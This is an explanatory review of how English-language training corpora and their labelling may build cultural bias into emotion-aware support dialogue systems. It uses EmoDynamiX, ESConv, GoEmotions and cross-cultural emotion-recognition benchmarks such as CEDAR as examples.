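# Cultural bias from English training data in emotion-aware dialogue systems

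## How a dialogue system reads emotion and chooses a strategy, and why English training data is a concern

An emotion-aware dialogue system estimates how a user feels and uses that estimate to shape its reply. Researchers build such systems for mental health support, everyday companionship and customer service. Many of the best-known research systems learned from English conversations, but societies differ in how people voice distress, contradict a superior or take advice from a stranger. A system that learned one set of habits may apply it to every user. This concern is hard to test because each system has several parts that learned from different data.

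### Recognise, plan, generate

*Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defines emotional support conversation as a dialogue in which a supporter tries to reduce a help-seeker's distress. The help-seeker arrives with a problem and a negative emotion whose intensity is rated from 1 to 5. The supporter knows neither at the start, and has to identify the problem, comfort the help-seeker and help them act on it. The conversation succeeds if the emotion is less intense at the end. Liu and colleagues based this outline on Hill's Helping Skills Theory, a model of how to support people through conversation, but replaced its middle stage, insight, with comforting, because reinterpreting someone's behaviour for them is risky for inexperienced supporters. They also published ESConv, a collection of English support chats in which every supporter message is labelled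 with its dialogue strategy, the kind of move the supporter makes in that turn.

*EmoDynamiX* (Wan, Labeau and Clavel, 2024) describes the usual design of a support system as a workflow of recognising, planning and generating. In an invented example of this workflow, a user writes that her manager has given her project to a colleague. The system asks how she found out, and she replies, "In the team meeting. It's fine, he's the manager."

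An emotion recogniser first takes each of her messages, with the rest of the conversation as context, and assigns a probability to every emotion on a fixed list. EmoDynamiX uses seven categories: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. For her reply, the recogniser might give neutral 0.6, sadness 0.25 and anger 0.1, with the remainder spread over the other four (these numbers, like the exchange, are invented). Meanwhile, a discourse parser identifies how the turns relate, linking the system's question to her first message as a clarification question and her reply to that question as an answer.

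Next, the strategy planner takes in the text, the emotion probabilities, the links and the system's own earlier strategies, and gives each possible strategy a probability. EmoDynamiX stops after this step, and an outside language model then writes a sentence that carries out the chosen strategy. *FiSMiness* (2025), a later paper on the same task, follows the same order of inferring a state, choosing a strategy and writing a response.

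The eight ESConv strategies would take this conversation in quite different directions:

| Strategy | What the supporter does | A possible reply to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks about the problem so that the user can spell it out | "Did he speak to you before the meeting?" |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Puts the user's account more briefly | "So you heard it when everyone else did." |
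| Reflection of feelings | Names the feeling the user seems to have | "That sounds humiliating." |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or emotion | "I lost a project that way once." |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Backs the user's strengths, motives or ideas | "You built that project, and people know it." |
| Providing suggestions | Proposes a way to change the situation | "You could ask him privately for his reasons." |
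| Information | Offers facts, resources or answers | "Some firms have a mediator for this." |
| Others | Covers everything else, such as pleasantries | "I'm glad you wrote." |

Several of these replies are defensible, and the best one depends on norms that aren't in the text. "That sounds humiliating" names a feeling the user chose not to express, which would make some people feel understood and others exposed. The suggestion to ask the manager for his reasons assumes that a subordinate may ask. Even "It's fine" could mean indifference, or it could be the only polite thing to say about one's manager.

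### Where English comes in

Components like these usually learn in two rounds. A network first learns general patterns from a large body of text (pre-training), and developers then train it further on a smaller, labelled collection for one job (fine-tuning). EmoDynamiX starts from RoBERTa, a pre-trained English encoder (a network that turns text into vectors that later components use). Wan and colleagues then trained the recogniser on everyday English dialogues, the parser on chat from an online game, and the planner on ESConv and a set of counselling transcripts. They also call the recogniser and the parser "pre-trained" because both finish training before the planner begins.

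A bias from English-language data could therefore enter at any of four places, and one that enters early could affect the later steps. If most of the hurt people in the recogniser's training data said they were hurt, the recogniser would learn to treat a message without emotional words as neutral. It would then mark the user's "It's fine" as neutral, and the planner, given no sign of distress, might move on to advice.

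That chain is plausible, and Wan and colleagues raised the general worry in their paper. In the part of the limitations section about other languages, they wrote that EmoDynamiX "may inherit cultural biases from these datasets", which could influence its choice of strategy. They did not test this. They evaluated the system on two English datasets and did not compare users from different cultures. The two works they cited in support, a survey of social norms and a book of anthropology, are about differences between societies. Neither examines a dialogue corpus or a computer system, so the citations make it credible that cultures differ in relevant ways but leave open whether the software inherits bias from its training data.

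### Tight and loose, high and low context

*Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of 6,823 people in 33 nations, conducted between 2000 and 2003. A culture is tighter the more strong norms it has and the less it tolerates people who break them. Six items measured how pervasive, clear and enforced respondents thought their country's norms were, for instance whether others strongly disapprove when someone acts inappropriately. Scores ran from 1.6 in Ukraine, the loosest, to 12.3 in Pakistan, the tightest, with the United States at 5.1.

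For a second measure, which is more relevant to emotional support, respondents rated how appropriate 12 behaviours, such as crying, arguing and laughing, would be in 15 settings, such as the workplace, a job interview and a doctor's office. Respondents in tighter nations rated the behaviours as less appropriate across these settings (a correlation of 0.55), and people in nations with more constraint described themselves as more cautious, better at controlling impulses and more watchful of their own conduct. Gelfand and colleagues did not study whether such people also show less emotion when they type to a machine, though that would be a natural guess.

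The samples were also modest, with about 200 people per nation, often from a single city. On average, nearly half were students. The team acknowledged that the samples were not nationally representative, though the scores agreed with other measures from representative samples.

In *Beyond Culture* (1976), the anthropologist Edward T. Hall argues that speakers differ in how much they put into words. In low-context communication the words carry most of the message, while in high-context communication the listener has to infer much of it from the relationship, the setting and shared history. Hall classed Japanese, Arabs and Southern Europeans as high-context, and Germans, Scandinavians and Americans as low-context, though he noted that Japanese life has situations of both sorts. Of the two theories, this one matters more for text-based systems, because the recogniser gets very little besides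 the words.

Hall's distinction between high-context and low-context cultures also has the weaker evidence behind it. In *Beyond culture or beyond control*, Kittler, Rygl and Mackinnon (2011) reviewed the research that classifies countries this way. They concluded that most of it rested on inadequate evidence and that the findings were mixed and often contradictory. They criticised the country classifications more than the underlying idea, which still has defenders. Marketing researchers have built a scale of contextual reasoning and social relations that predicted whether someone was Chinese, Israeli or American in four studies with 1,285 participants. This gives the idea some support, although the scale succeeded partly because the first study chose items that distinguished Americans from Chinese. A laboratory at the University of Waterloo is also studying the idea under the name "context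 dependence", according to the university's *Intercultural Communication* page. Hall's distinction seems good enough to suggest what might go wrong when a system reads "It's fine", but a list of high-context countries is a poor basis for deciding who needs a different system.

### Why country and language are poor stand-ins

Nearly all the research in this area sorts people by nationality or language, because both are easy to record. Gelfand and colleagues' figures show that these categories are rough, since English-speaking countries can score very differently on the same measure. The researchers ran the survey in English in both New Zealand and Singapore, which scored 3.9 and 10.4. Britain scored 6.9, closer to Austria than to New Zealand.

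People within a nation also differ. The intraclass correlation for the tightness scale was 0.13, so a respondent's nation accounted for about 13% of the variation in individual answers, and the rest was among people in the same country. National averages can still be dependable (their reliability was 0.97), but a dialogue system can infer little about an individual user from them. In *The Influence of Cultural Individualism-Collectivism, Self Construals, and Individual Values*, Gudykunst and colleagues (1996) present a causal model in which culture affects how directly people communicate by shaping their self-image and values, which vary within a country.

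Critics in management research go further. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) lists long-running disputes over whether "national culture" exists in a measurable form, whether pairs of opposing values can describe it, and whether the samples are representative. *Boundary Crossing and Reflexivity Navigating the Complexity of Cultural and Linguistic Identity* (2024) objects to treating national cultures as static and bounded, because people move, mix and hold several identities at once.

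A dataset's language is also a poor guide to who made it. ESConv is in English, but a team led by Tsinghua University in Beijing designed it. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 146 studies of AI for mental health dialogue and attributed 37% to China, 17% to India and 7% to the United States.

### Other faults that look like cultural bias

Cultural bias is a systematic error or mismatch that affects people of some cultures more than others because a model applies the norms of a different culture. If the exchange about the lost project took place in Korean and the system answered a user in Seoul with brisk career tips, that one bad reply would not by itself be an example of cultural bias.

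The model may know little Korean and have missed the tone of the phrase. That could happen even if Koreans and Americans had identical norms, and more Korean text would fix it. One way to test this is to look at Korean users who write fluent English. If the mismatch persists, the model's weak Korean is not the whole explanation.

The reply may also be an ordinary mistake of a kind that all users commonly get. Wan and colleagues' recogniser was right on 82% of utterances in its own English test set, but 83% of the labels in that dataset are "neutral". Its macro F1, a score that weights the seven emotions equally, was 53 out of 100. A recogniser this unreliable will misread many Americans too, so its errors are evidence of bias only if they fall more heavily on one group.

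A domain gap, meaning a difference in subject or setting between training data and use, is harder to rule out. It would affect an American user as much as a Korean one. Wan and colleagues used a parser trained on game chat to analyze emotional support conversations. When they replaced the parser's links with simple turn order, macro F1 for strategy prediction on ESConv fell only from 27.7 to 26.6. They suggested that the gap between game chat and support conversations had limited the parser's usefulness.

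Strategy preference bias, a model's tendency to overuse certain strategies regardless of the user, is also not cultural in itself, but it can affect some users more than others. A planner that offers everyone suggestions works worst for people who dislike unrequested advice, and how much people dislike it may well vary by culture. These faults occur together in practice, and a simple comparison of Korean and English conversations cannot separate them.

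### One model in place of three steps

Dialogue systems no longer typically use a separate recogniser, parser and planner. Lee and colleagues reviewed work from 2020 to May 2024 and found that highly cited research before ChatGPT relied on specialised models for narrow tasks, while later research turned to general-purpose language models. Such a model can process the conversation and write the reply without a separate planning step. It can contain the same assumptions about distress and advice, but they are harder to locate because it has no separate recogniser to replace. A developer of EmoDynamiX, by contrast, could swap in a recogniser trained on Japanese conversations and see which strategies changed.

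These general-purpose models are also the ones people use for emotional support. For *From Chatbots to Confidants*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries in November 2025 and asked whether they had used an AI chatbot for this purpose. The share who had was 59.0% in the United Kingdom, 49.0% in Spain, 31.5% in the United States, 29.2% in Italy, 24.6% in Germany, 20.8% in the Netherlands and 20.2% in France. About half of the 1,343 users had done so to manage stress or anxiety, and ChatGPT was by far the most common choice.

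British and American users also had a better opinion of these systems than continental Europeans did. This could reflect culture, but Amat-Lefort and colleagues point out that it could equally reflect a better product in English, so culture and language ability are again hard to separate. After they controlled for age, social status and other personal characteristics, country accounted for only 4% to 6% of the variation in users' trust, perceived benefits and intention to use the systems.

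The adoption figures need some caution because they come from an online panel and a single question that people may have understood differently in different languages. The survey also covered only western Europe and the United States, so it has no figures for Japan, Pakistan or Singapore, where the theories of Hall and of Gelfand and colleagues suggest a larger mismatch with American norms.

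## What the training corpora contain: who spoke, who labelled, and which labels were allowed

People who worry that dialogue systems apply American norms to everyone assume that the systems' English training data carry those norms. That depends on who spoke in the conversations, who labelled them and which labels were allowed. Published descriptions of the main corpora only partly answer these questions, but they show that some of the people involved were not Western.

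### The corpora behind EmoDynamiX

EmoDynamiX was trained on four labelled corpora. Its emotion recogniser was trained on everyday conversations from *DailyDialog* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2017). Its discourse parser was trained on STAC, a corpus of game chat described in *Discourse Structure and Dialogue Acts in Multiparty Dialogue* (Asher, Hunter and colleagues, 2016). For the strategy planner, Wan and colleagues used ESConv and, separately, AnnoMI, a set of counselling sessions transcribed from online videos (Wu, Balloccu and colleagues, 2022, *ANNO-MI*).

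| Corpus | Text and speakers | Who labelled it | Labels | Size | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | Practice dialogues from websites for learners of English; writers unknown | Three experts in dialogue and communication; location not reported | Ekman's six emotions and "other" | 13,118 dialogues | 78.9% |
| STAC | Chat among players of *The Settlers of Catan* | Four people without training in linguistics, then experts; location not reported | 16 discourse relations | 1,081 dialogues | Kappa 0.72 for links, 0.58 for naming them |
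| ESConv | Live chats between crowd workers; countries not reported | The supporters themselves | Eight strategies | 1,053 dialogues at publication, 1,300 now | Not reported for strategies |
| AnnoMI | Demonstrations of counselling on YouTube and Vimeo | Ten therapists from an international network | Four therapist behaviours, three kinds of client talk | 133 dialogues | Kappa 0.74 for therapists, 0.47 for clients |

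Kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance. A kappa of 0 means annotators agreed no more often than they would by labelling at random, and 1 means they always agreed. Li and colleagues instead report a percentage, 78.9%, which looks better than it is. One label covers 83% of DailyDialog's utterances, so two people who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 71% of the time. If 78.9% is the plain rate of agreement on emotions, which they do not specify, it corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.28.

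For ESConv, Liu and colleagues asked other trained supporters to check the strategy labels, then corrected 139 labels. They did not report how often two supporters would have picked the same strategy. The corpus has since grown, and *Emotional Support Conversation*, the page by Liu, Zheng and colleagues that accompanies the data, lists 1,300 conversations on ten kinds of problem. Lee and colleagues found 330 citations of ESConv by June 2025, so it matters well beyond EmoDynamiX.

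### Situations and manners of speaking

A recogniser can learn only the ways of showing distress that its corpus contains, and DailyDialog contains very little distress. Of its approximately 103,000 utterances, 1.1% are labelled as sadness and 0.17%, or fewer than 200, as fear. Happiness accounts for 12.5%. Only 113 conversations, or 0.8%, begin with a negative emotion and end with a positive one, which is the change emotional support is meant to bring about.

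*Emotion Recognition in Conversation using Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2022) notes that the texts are also teaching material for English as a second language, and that each is short and keeps to one topic. Li and colleagues count this tidiness as an advantage over chat from social networks. But a textbook dialogue shows how its writer thinks people ought to talk. In the example Li and colleagues print, one speaker opens by announcing a worry, the other asks what it is, and advice about breathing deeply follows two lines later. Real people often take much longer to mention a worry, and some never do. If the example is typical, the recogniser learned from speakers who state their feelings at once.

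MELD takes its conversations from television and IEMOCAP from actors' performances, so both contain emotion written or performed for an audience. Wan and colleagues preferred DailyDialog to such corpora because its topics were closer to everyday problems. EmpatheticDialogues, another English corpus, has only one emotion label per conversation, so it is less useful for tracking how a feeling changes from message to message.

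STAC's speakers were playing a board game in which they traded wood, clay and sheep and competed to win. Some of the talk is friendly and joking, and refusals are short ("got none, sorry") and not always honest. In one exchange, a player asks for ore, and another player who holds two units replies, "nope sorry". Asher and colleagues point out that players withhold information and arguably lie because their interests conflict. Answers to questions make up 24% of the labelled relations and corrections only 2%. The training portion of STAC has just 189 corrections.

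These players are the easiest speakers to locate. According to IRIT, the Toulouse laboratory where Asher and colleagues worked, project members at the University of Edinburgh collected the games. In a sample of the chat, one player asks another whether they are an Informatics student. Chat collected at a British university plausibly reflects Western conversational habits, although its students come from many countries.

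ESConv is closer to the intended use. Its 532 help-seekers described problems from their own lives, and three quarters of these problems were current. For the original release, each help-seeker had to choose one of five categories: ongoing depression, a job crisis, a breakup, problems with friends or academic pressure. Someone in conflict with parents or in-laws had to put the problem in one of these categories. The conversations took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, which Liu and colleagues think may explain why depression and job trouble were so common.

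AnnoMI covers an even narrower range. Its sessions demonstrate motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps clients find their own reasons to change a habit. Drinking and smoking are the most frequent topics. Wu and colleagues found 346 suitable videos and used the 119 whose owners gave permission, so the corpus reflects what trainers chose to demonstrate and agreed to share.

### Whose reading the labels record

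Annotators infer what a speaker felt or meant using their own sense of how people talk. This is easiest to see when speakers and annotators come from different places. In *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had 82 raters, all native English speakers from India, label 58,009 English Reddit comments with any of 27 emotions or as neutral.

The raters saw each comment without its author or forum, and had instructions to choose neutral if they weren't sure of any emotion. A model trained on these labels therefore learns how a group of Indian readers interpreted Reddit users' short remarks, rather than what those users felt. Many of the users presumably lived outside India.

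Agreement among the raters can't show whether they interpreted the comments correctly. At least two raters chose the same emotion for 94% of the comments, but three or more did so for only 31%. Kappa ranged from 0.75 for gratitude to 0.34 for sadness, 0.22 for embarrassment and under 0.10 for grief. The low figures show that some emotions are hard to recognise in a short text. Even a high kappa shows only that the raters were consistent. If they all took a sarcastic American "nice work" as admiration, kappa would be high, and a test set labelled by the same people would mark the model correct for making the same mistake.

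Demszky and colleagues had a reason not to worry too much about their raters' origin. They cite an earlier experiment in which the emotion judgments of Indian and American English speakers varied along largely the same dimensions. However, that experiment used tone of voice, and two groups can share the same dimensions but place a particular comment differently along them. Demszky and colleagues list the raters' origin among the dataset's possible biases and leave a cross-cultural test to future work.

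Discourse labels have the same problem. *Molweni* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applied STAC's 16 relations to 10,000 conversations from a support channel for Ubuntu, a free operating system. The ten annotators were computer science undergraduates and non-native speakers of English. Their location isn't reported, but the project's lead authors worked in Harbin, in north-eastern China, so the students may well have been Chinese. Clarification questions make up 24% of the relations in Molweni and 2.5% in STAC. Most of that difference probably reflects the subject, since fixing a computer requires more questions than trading goods in a game, as STAC's speakers did. Some of it could reflect how the students read the messages. Testing this would require both groups of annotators to label the same conversations.

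Some earlier support systems used common-sense knowledge instead of emotion labels. They passed the user's message to COMET, a language model trained on ATOMIC, a large collection of everyday knowledge about events and their effects. COMET returned the emotional reaction a person would be likely to have. For someone whose manager has given her project to a colleague, it might return "angry". Wan and colleagues consider this knowledge too general to capture subtle differences in feeling. It also raises a cultural problem, because what counts as a normal reaction depends on whose common sense went into the collection.

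The cultural origins of these corpora are mixed or unknown, so "English data means Western norms" describes them poorly. Nobody has reported who wrote DailyDialog's conversations, and the team that collected them worked in Hong Kong, mainland China and Germany. The location of ESConv's workers is also unknown. GoEmotions combines comments from a mainly English-speaking website with labels from Indian raters, and replacing those raters with Americans would change the labels on the same comments. A model trained on such a mixture could misjudge Americans too, and its errors need not favour any one country.

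Western influence is easier to find in the theories that the teams used. ESConv's supporters had to take a tutorial based on Helping Skills Theory, which comes from a textbook published by the American Psychological Association, and pass a quiz before talking to anyone. Supporters from outside the West would have had the same training. AnnoMI's labels draw on coding manuals for motivational interviewing, one of them from the University of New Mexico. DailyDialog's emotion categories come from the American psychologist Paul Ekman. This doesn't prove that the theories fail elsewhere, but a check for cultural bias should cover them as well as the speakers' nationalities.

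### Emotions that have no label

Ekman proposed six primary emotions that he regarded as universal: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Even if people everywhere have these emotions, they may not be enough to describe a conversation. Li and colleagues had to add a seventh category for other emotions, and most of their utterances ended up there. They concede in a footnote that Ekman's scheme may not suit the data, given this imbalance, but they kept it for consistency with earlier work.

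Li and colleagues called this category "other", but later researchers renamed it. *Emotion Recognition in Conversation using Probabilistic Soft Logic* calls it "no emotion", and Wan and colleagues call it "neutral". Most of the utterances in it are probably unemotional, such as questions about weekend plans. But the category also includes any feeling outside the six named emotions, and the new names wrongly describe those feelings as unemotional.

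A user might write, "I got laid off in March. I still leave the house every morning so my parents won't know." Many readers would recognise shame, but DailyDialog's label list doesn't include it, so an annotator could choose sadness, fear or "other". If the annotator chose "other", EmoDynamiX's recogniser would learn to classify the message as neutral.

In GoEmotions, a rater could label the same message as embarrassment, because the corpus's definition of embarrassment includes shame. But Demszky and colleagues also provide a version that reduces the 27 emotions to Ekman's six, where embarrassment becomes sadness. The user's shame is thus labelled neutral in one corpus and sadness in another, and a strategy planner can't tell from either label that the user may be afraid of being judged.

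Such cases are common in emotional support. ESConv's help-seekers chose their main emotion from a list of seven that Liu and colleagues had drawn up from pilot conversations. In the original release, 26.7% chose anxiety, 26.2% depression and 2.8% shame. Together these make up more than half of the help-seekers, and none of the three emotions is on the recogniser's list. Anxiety is at least close to fear, and depression to sadness, but the list has nothing close to shame.

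Wan and colleagues partly address this by mixing the basic emotions. Their planner represents the user's state as g = p₁E₁ + … + p₇E₇, where each p is the recogniser's probability for an emotion and each E is a list of numbers that the planner has learned for that emotion. In one ESConv conversation, they interpret a mixture of moderate sadness and a little anger as frustration. Removing the mixtures lowered macro F1 for strategy prediction on ESConv from 27.7 to 25.9.

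But this works for shame only if the recogniser gives it a distinct mixture. Suppose the recogniser gives the message about the lost job neutral 0.5, sadness 0.4 and fear 0.1, and gives the same scores to a message from someone who is tired and dreading Monday. The two users then have the same g. The recogniser wasn't trained to tell them apart, because annotators had no way to mark the difference. The planner also receives the text itself, so it may still detect the shame that the recogniser missed.

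Korean has emotion words that fit these lists even less well. Lee, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual, Not Multicultural*, built a set of Korean dialogues that includes *jeong* and *han*, neither of which has a direct English equivalent. *Jeong* is roughly the attachment people form by spending time together, and it can persist when they no longer get on. An annotator using Ekman's list would have to label a message about *jeong* as happiness or sadness, depending on the state of the relationship that day. GoEmotions has "love" and "caring", which are closer but leave out the shared history.

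A longer list of labels would help, but it has its own problems. Demszky and colleagues dropped several emotions after pilot rounds, including heartbreak, indifference and calmness, because raters seldom chose them, confused them with others or found them hard to detect in text. This is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it favours emotions that people express openly. The remaining categories with the highest agreement tend to be those with telltale words, such as "thanks" for gratitude. Even a common feeling is likely to be dropped for the same reasons if speakers usually leave it implicit. DailyDialog's omission of shame was a choice, since at least one older corpus, a collection of personal reports from about 3,000 people of different cultural backgrounds, had a category for it.

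### Strategy labels and the idea of good support

In ESConv, supporters labelled their own strategies during the chat. They chose each strategy from a list of eight, then wrote a message that applied it, so the labels, unlike emotion labels, needed no interpretation afterwards. The supporter's choice became the correct answer that a planner learns to predict. Wan and colleagues, for example, trained EmoDynamiX to predict it from the five preceding messages.

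The supporters' ideas about good support therefore enter the planner directly, without passing through emotion recognition, so a better emotion recogniser can't correct them. Suppose a perfect recogniser detected that the user who wrote "It's fine, he's the manager" felt humiliated. The planner would still do what ESConv's supporters tended to do with humiliated people, which might be to name the feeling aloud. Wan and colleagues gave rare strategies extra weight in training, which reduces the planner's bias towards the most common ones but doesn't change which strategy counts as correct in a given conversation.

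There is good evidence that models pick up these habits. Liu and colleagues trained a model on ESConv to select a strategy and then write the reply. In 300 conversations with people, the model's mix of strategies at each stage closely matched that of the human supporters, with questions early on and suggestions later. Without knowing the workers' countries, though, we can't tell from the corpus whether the supporters' behaviour is specific to a culture.

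Selection made the supporters' behaviour more uniform. Of 5,449 applicants, 425 passed the training. In the tutorial, they learned to explore, comfort and act, in that order, and the definition of "providing suggestions" included a warning not to "overstep and tell them what to do". Liu and colleagues then kept mostly the conversations in which the help-seeker felt better afterwards and rated the supporter as understanding and relevant. A style of support that suited few of these help-seekers would have scored badly and been filtered out. That style may be more useful to someone who expects firm instructions from an older or more experienced person.

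Even within English, norms of support vary with the supporter's role. Lee and colleagues describe ESConv as highly aligned with psychological counselling, but *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) treats it as peer support because self-disclosure and small talk, which professional norms discourage, are common in it. The second description fits the data better, since supporters talked about their own experience in 9.4% of their messages. A planner trained on ESConv may therefore self-disclose more than a counsellor would, and an evaluator could mistake this for a cultural difference.

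AnnoMI is more explicit about what counts as good support. Wu and colleagues classed 110 of its conversations as high quality and 23 as low quality, based on titles and descriptions such as "How NOT to do Motivational Interviewing". In the high-quality sessions the therapist centres on the client and shows empathy, while in the low-quality ones the therapist mostly gives instructions and suggestions. According to the utterance labels, therapists gave information or advice in 33% of their utterances in the low-quality sessions and 11% in the high-quality ones. They reflected the client's words back in 7% of their utterances in the low-quality sessions and 28% in the high-quality ones.

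Wan and colleagues removed all 23 low-quality conversations so that the planner would learn only strategies with a positive effect. They also merged advice, giving options and negotiating goals into one strategy, "provide suggestion", because the corpus was small and some labels were rare. As a result, the planner could no longer distinguish telling a client what to do from offering a few possibilities and letting the client choose. The finer labels were already unreliable, since Wu and colleagues had found low agreement on such subtypes in a preliminary study. The actors and therapists in the low-quality conversations were demonstrating mistakes by the standards of motivational interviewing, and neither team asked clients from different cultures whether they also considered these mistakes.

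## How emotion recognition fails across cultures

A recogniser assigns labels based on the vectors its encoder produces, so its errors can begin in the encoder. If the encoder gives two feelings nearly the same vector, the recogniser will have difficulty distinguishing them. EmoDynamiX's encoder learned from English text, so a developer serving Japanese users would probably replace it with a multilingual one. That helps only if the multilingual encoder relates Japanese emotion words to one another roughly as Japanese speakers do.

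Most research on this subject has tested general-purpose language models, which differ substantially from EmoDynamiX's small recogniser. The results are decent evidence that emotion recognition can fail across cultures, but weaker evidence of how badly a system like EmoDynamiX would do.

### Emotion words in a multilingual encoder

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, examined encoders for English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They couldn't compare the encoders' vectors directly, because separately trained networks use unrelated coordinates, and the position of "joy" in one has no meaning in another. But distances within each network can be compared. If joy is close to happiness and far from anger in two networks, they represent joy similarly.

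The team took 271 English emotion words and put each into two short sentences, such as "I feel joy" and "I am joyful". The average of the two sentence vectors stood for the emotion. For the other languages they translated the sentences by machine and had native speakers check some of them. Within each model they then measured the distance d from one emotion to all the others, and correlated that list of distances with the same list from a second model:

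r(joy) = corr( [d_A(joy, anger), d_A(joy, sadness), …], [d_B(joy, anger), d_B(joy, sadness), …] )

For each emotion, its distances to other emotions in one model are correlated with the same distances in a second model. Averaging the 271 correlations gives one figure for how similarly the two models arrange emotions. In the paper's illustration, joy's distances to four other emotions are 13.05, 9.85, 12.55 and 2.23 in an English model, and 28.44, 6.68, 28.48 and 4.25 in a multilingual one. The scales differ, but the distances mostly rise and fall together, with a correlation of about 0.83.

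The similarity between the arrangements of English and Japanese emotions was only 0.055 when each language had its own model, but 0.485 in XLM-RoBERTa, a single model for many languages. Similarity to English also rose for Spanish (from 0.222 to 0.628) and Chinese (from 0.213 to 0.437). These three languages changed more than English did. The arrangement of English emotions in XLM-RoBERTa had a similarity of 0.758 to that in an English-only model, while the equivalent figures for the other languages were between 0.318 and 0.378. Havaldar and colleagues concluded that multilingual training anchors other languages' emotion words to English.

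The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is hard to interpret. The single-language models also differed in their training text, so a similarity near zero doesn't mean that Japanese and American feelings have nothing in common. With a different distance measure, the single-language figures for Spanish and Chinese turned negative, though the rise in the multilingual model remained. Some rise is desirable, since "sadness" and its Japanese translation do overlap. Without a comparable measurement from people, nobody can tell whether 0.485 is too high. And because the original list of emotions was in English, the test left out Japanese feelings that English has no word for.

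They also looked for a difference that psychologists have documented between Americans, who tend to express pride more openly, and Japanese people, who find shame more acceptable. On a map of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is, English "proud" should then be more pleasant and more intense than its Japanese counterpart, and English "ashamed" less pleasant. Both differences in pleasantness appeared but were slight, and the difference in intensity did not appear. The team called the result inconclusive.

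### Situations chosen because people disagree

An odd arrangement of vectors matters only if it leads to wrong answers. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured the answers directly with CEDAR, a benchmark with agreed answers for situations that people from different cultures interpret differently. In one situation, white lanterns suggest mourning to many East Asians, while others may find them peaceful or even festive.

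CEDAR has 10,962 items, made up of 1,566 situations in each of seven languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili). In each language, 400 of the situations come with an image. The texts address the reader as "you" and avoid emotion words, and the answer is one of 14 emotions. At least five native speakers labelled each item in their language, and the most common label became the correct answer. If there was no majority, two more annotators labelled the item. A Japanese item can therefore have a different correct answer from its English translation.

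These are the scores of five leading models on the text-only items, in per cent:

| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic | Chinese | Swahili | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8 | 33.6 | 49.7 | 47.5 | 38.3 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 43.1 | 46.5 | 36.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 56.7 | 49.9 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 41.2 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 55.2 | 52.9 | 48.0 | 43.2 | 38.1 | 37.2 |
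| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 44.6 | 46.6 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 43.0 |

All five models did best in English. They all did worse in Japanese than in Swahili, even though far more Japanese text is available for training, so weak language skills can't be the whole explanation. The scores also don't divide neatly between Western and non-Western languages, since Claude 4.5 Sonnet did much worse in Spanish than in Arabic.

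These scores do not estimate how often a model would be right in everyday use, because Dai and colleagues chose items that produced disagreement. They started with about 42,000 candidate texts, had three models guess the emotion in each language, and discarded any text for which the guesses were the same in every language. This removed the situations that everyone reacts to in the same way, which are presumably common in daily life.

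The filter may also have removed some of the clearest cases of cultural bias. Suppose Japanese and American readers would react differently to a situation, but the models gave the American answer in both languages. Because the answers matched, the filter would remove the item before any Japanese annotator saw it. Two of the three filtering models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also tested.

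CEDAR's annotators often disagreed too. About four fifths of the text items had a credible second answer. When Dai and colleagues accepted either of the two most common answers as correct, GPT-4o still did better in English than in Japanese, with macro F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.59. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores were 0.63 and 0.58, a far smaller gap than the 32 points in the table. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but many of Claude's "wrong" answers in Japanese seem to be ones that a minority of Japanese annotators also gave.

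### Which emotions the models miss

To see which emotions a model overuses, Dai and colleagues divided the number of times it gave an emotion by the number of times the annotators did:

ρ(e) = N(model answered e) / N(annotators answered e)

A ρ above 1 means the model reports that emotion more often than people do. On the items with images, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a ρ of 3.00 for amusement and 0.35 for awe, so it reported amusement three times as often as people did and awe about a third as often. Because ρ only compares totals, a model could score exactly 1 for amusement and be wrong about every amusing scene, so ρ has to be read alongside accuracy.

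A second measure sorts the 14 emotions into four groups by how pleasant and how intense they are, then compares the model's share of answers in each group with the annotators' share. In English, the difference was close to zero for most models. In Japanese, they chose the unpleasant, low-intensity group (sadness and embarrassment) about 20 percentage points less often than the annotators did.

Japanese annotators chose embarrassment for 326 of the 1,166 text situations, against 166 for English annotators. The two emotions together made up 34% of the Japanese answers, so the models must typically have given them less than half as often as people did. Unlike DailyDialog, CEDAR included embarrassment as a label, and the models still underused it, so adding the missing label would probably not be enough to fix EmoDynamiX's recogniser.

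### Newer models

*ArtECulture* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in any of these studies, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in August 2026. For each of 6,792 artworks, the models had to predict, from nine options, the emotion that most native English speakers had reported on seeing it, and do the same for native Chinese and Arabic speakers. All three groups reported the same emotion for only 13.6% of the works.

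All 16 models in the study did best on the English speakers' answers. GPT-5.5 was right 58.6% of the time for English, 41.8% for Chinese and 32.0% for Arabic. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.2%, 51.3% and 33.0%. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best overall result, with 59.2%, 50.8% and 39.6%.

People don't agree perfectly about paintings either. On average, the most common emotion received 71% of the English speakers' votes, 76% of the Chinese speakers' and 70% of the Arabic speakers'. These figures roughly indicate how well a typical member of each group would score, though they are slightly too high because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about 12 points below them in English, 25 in Chinese and 31 in Arabic.

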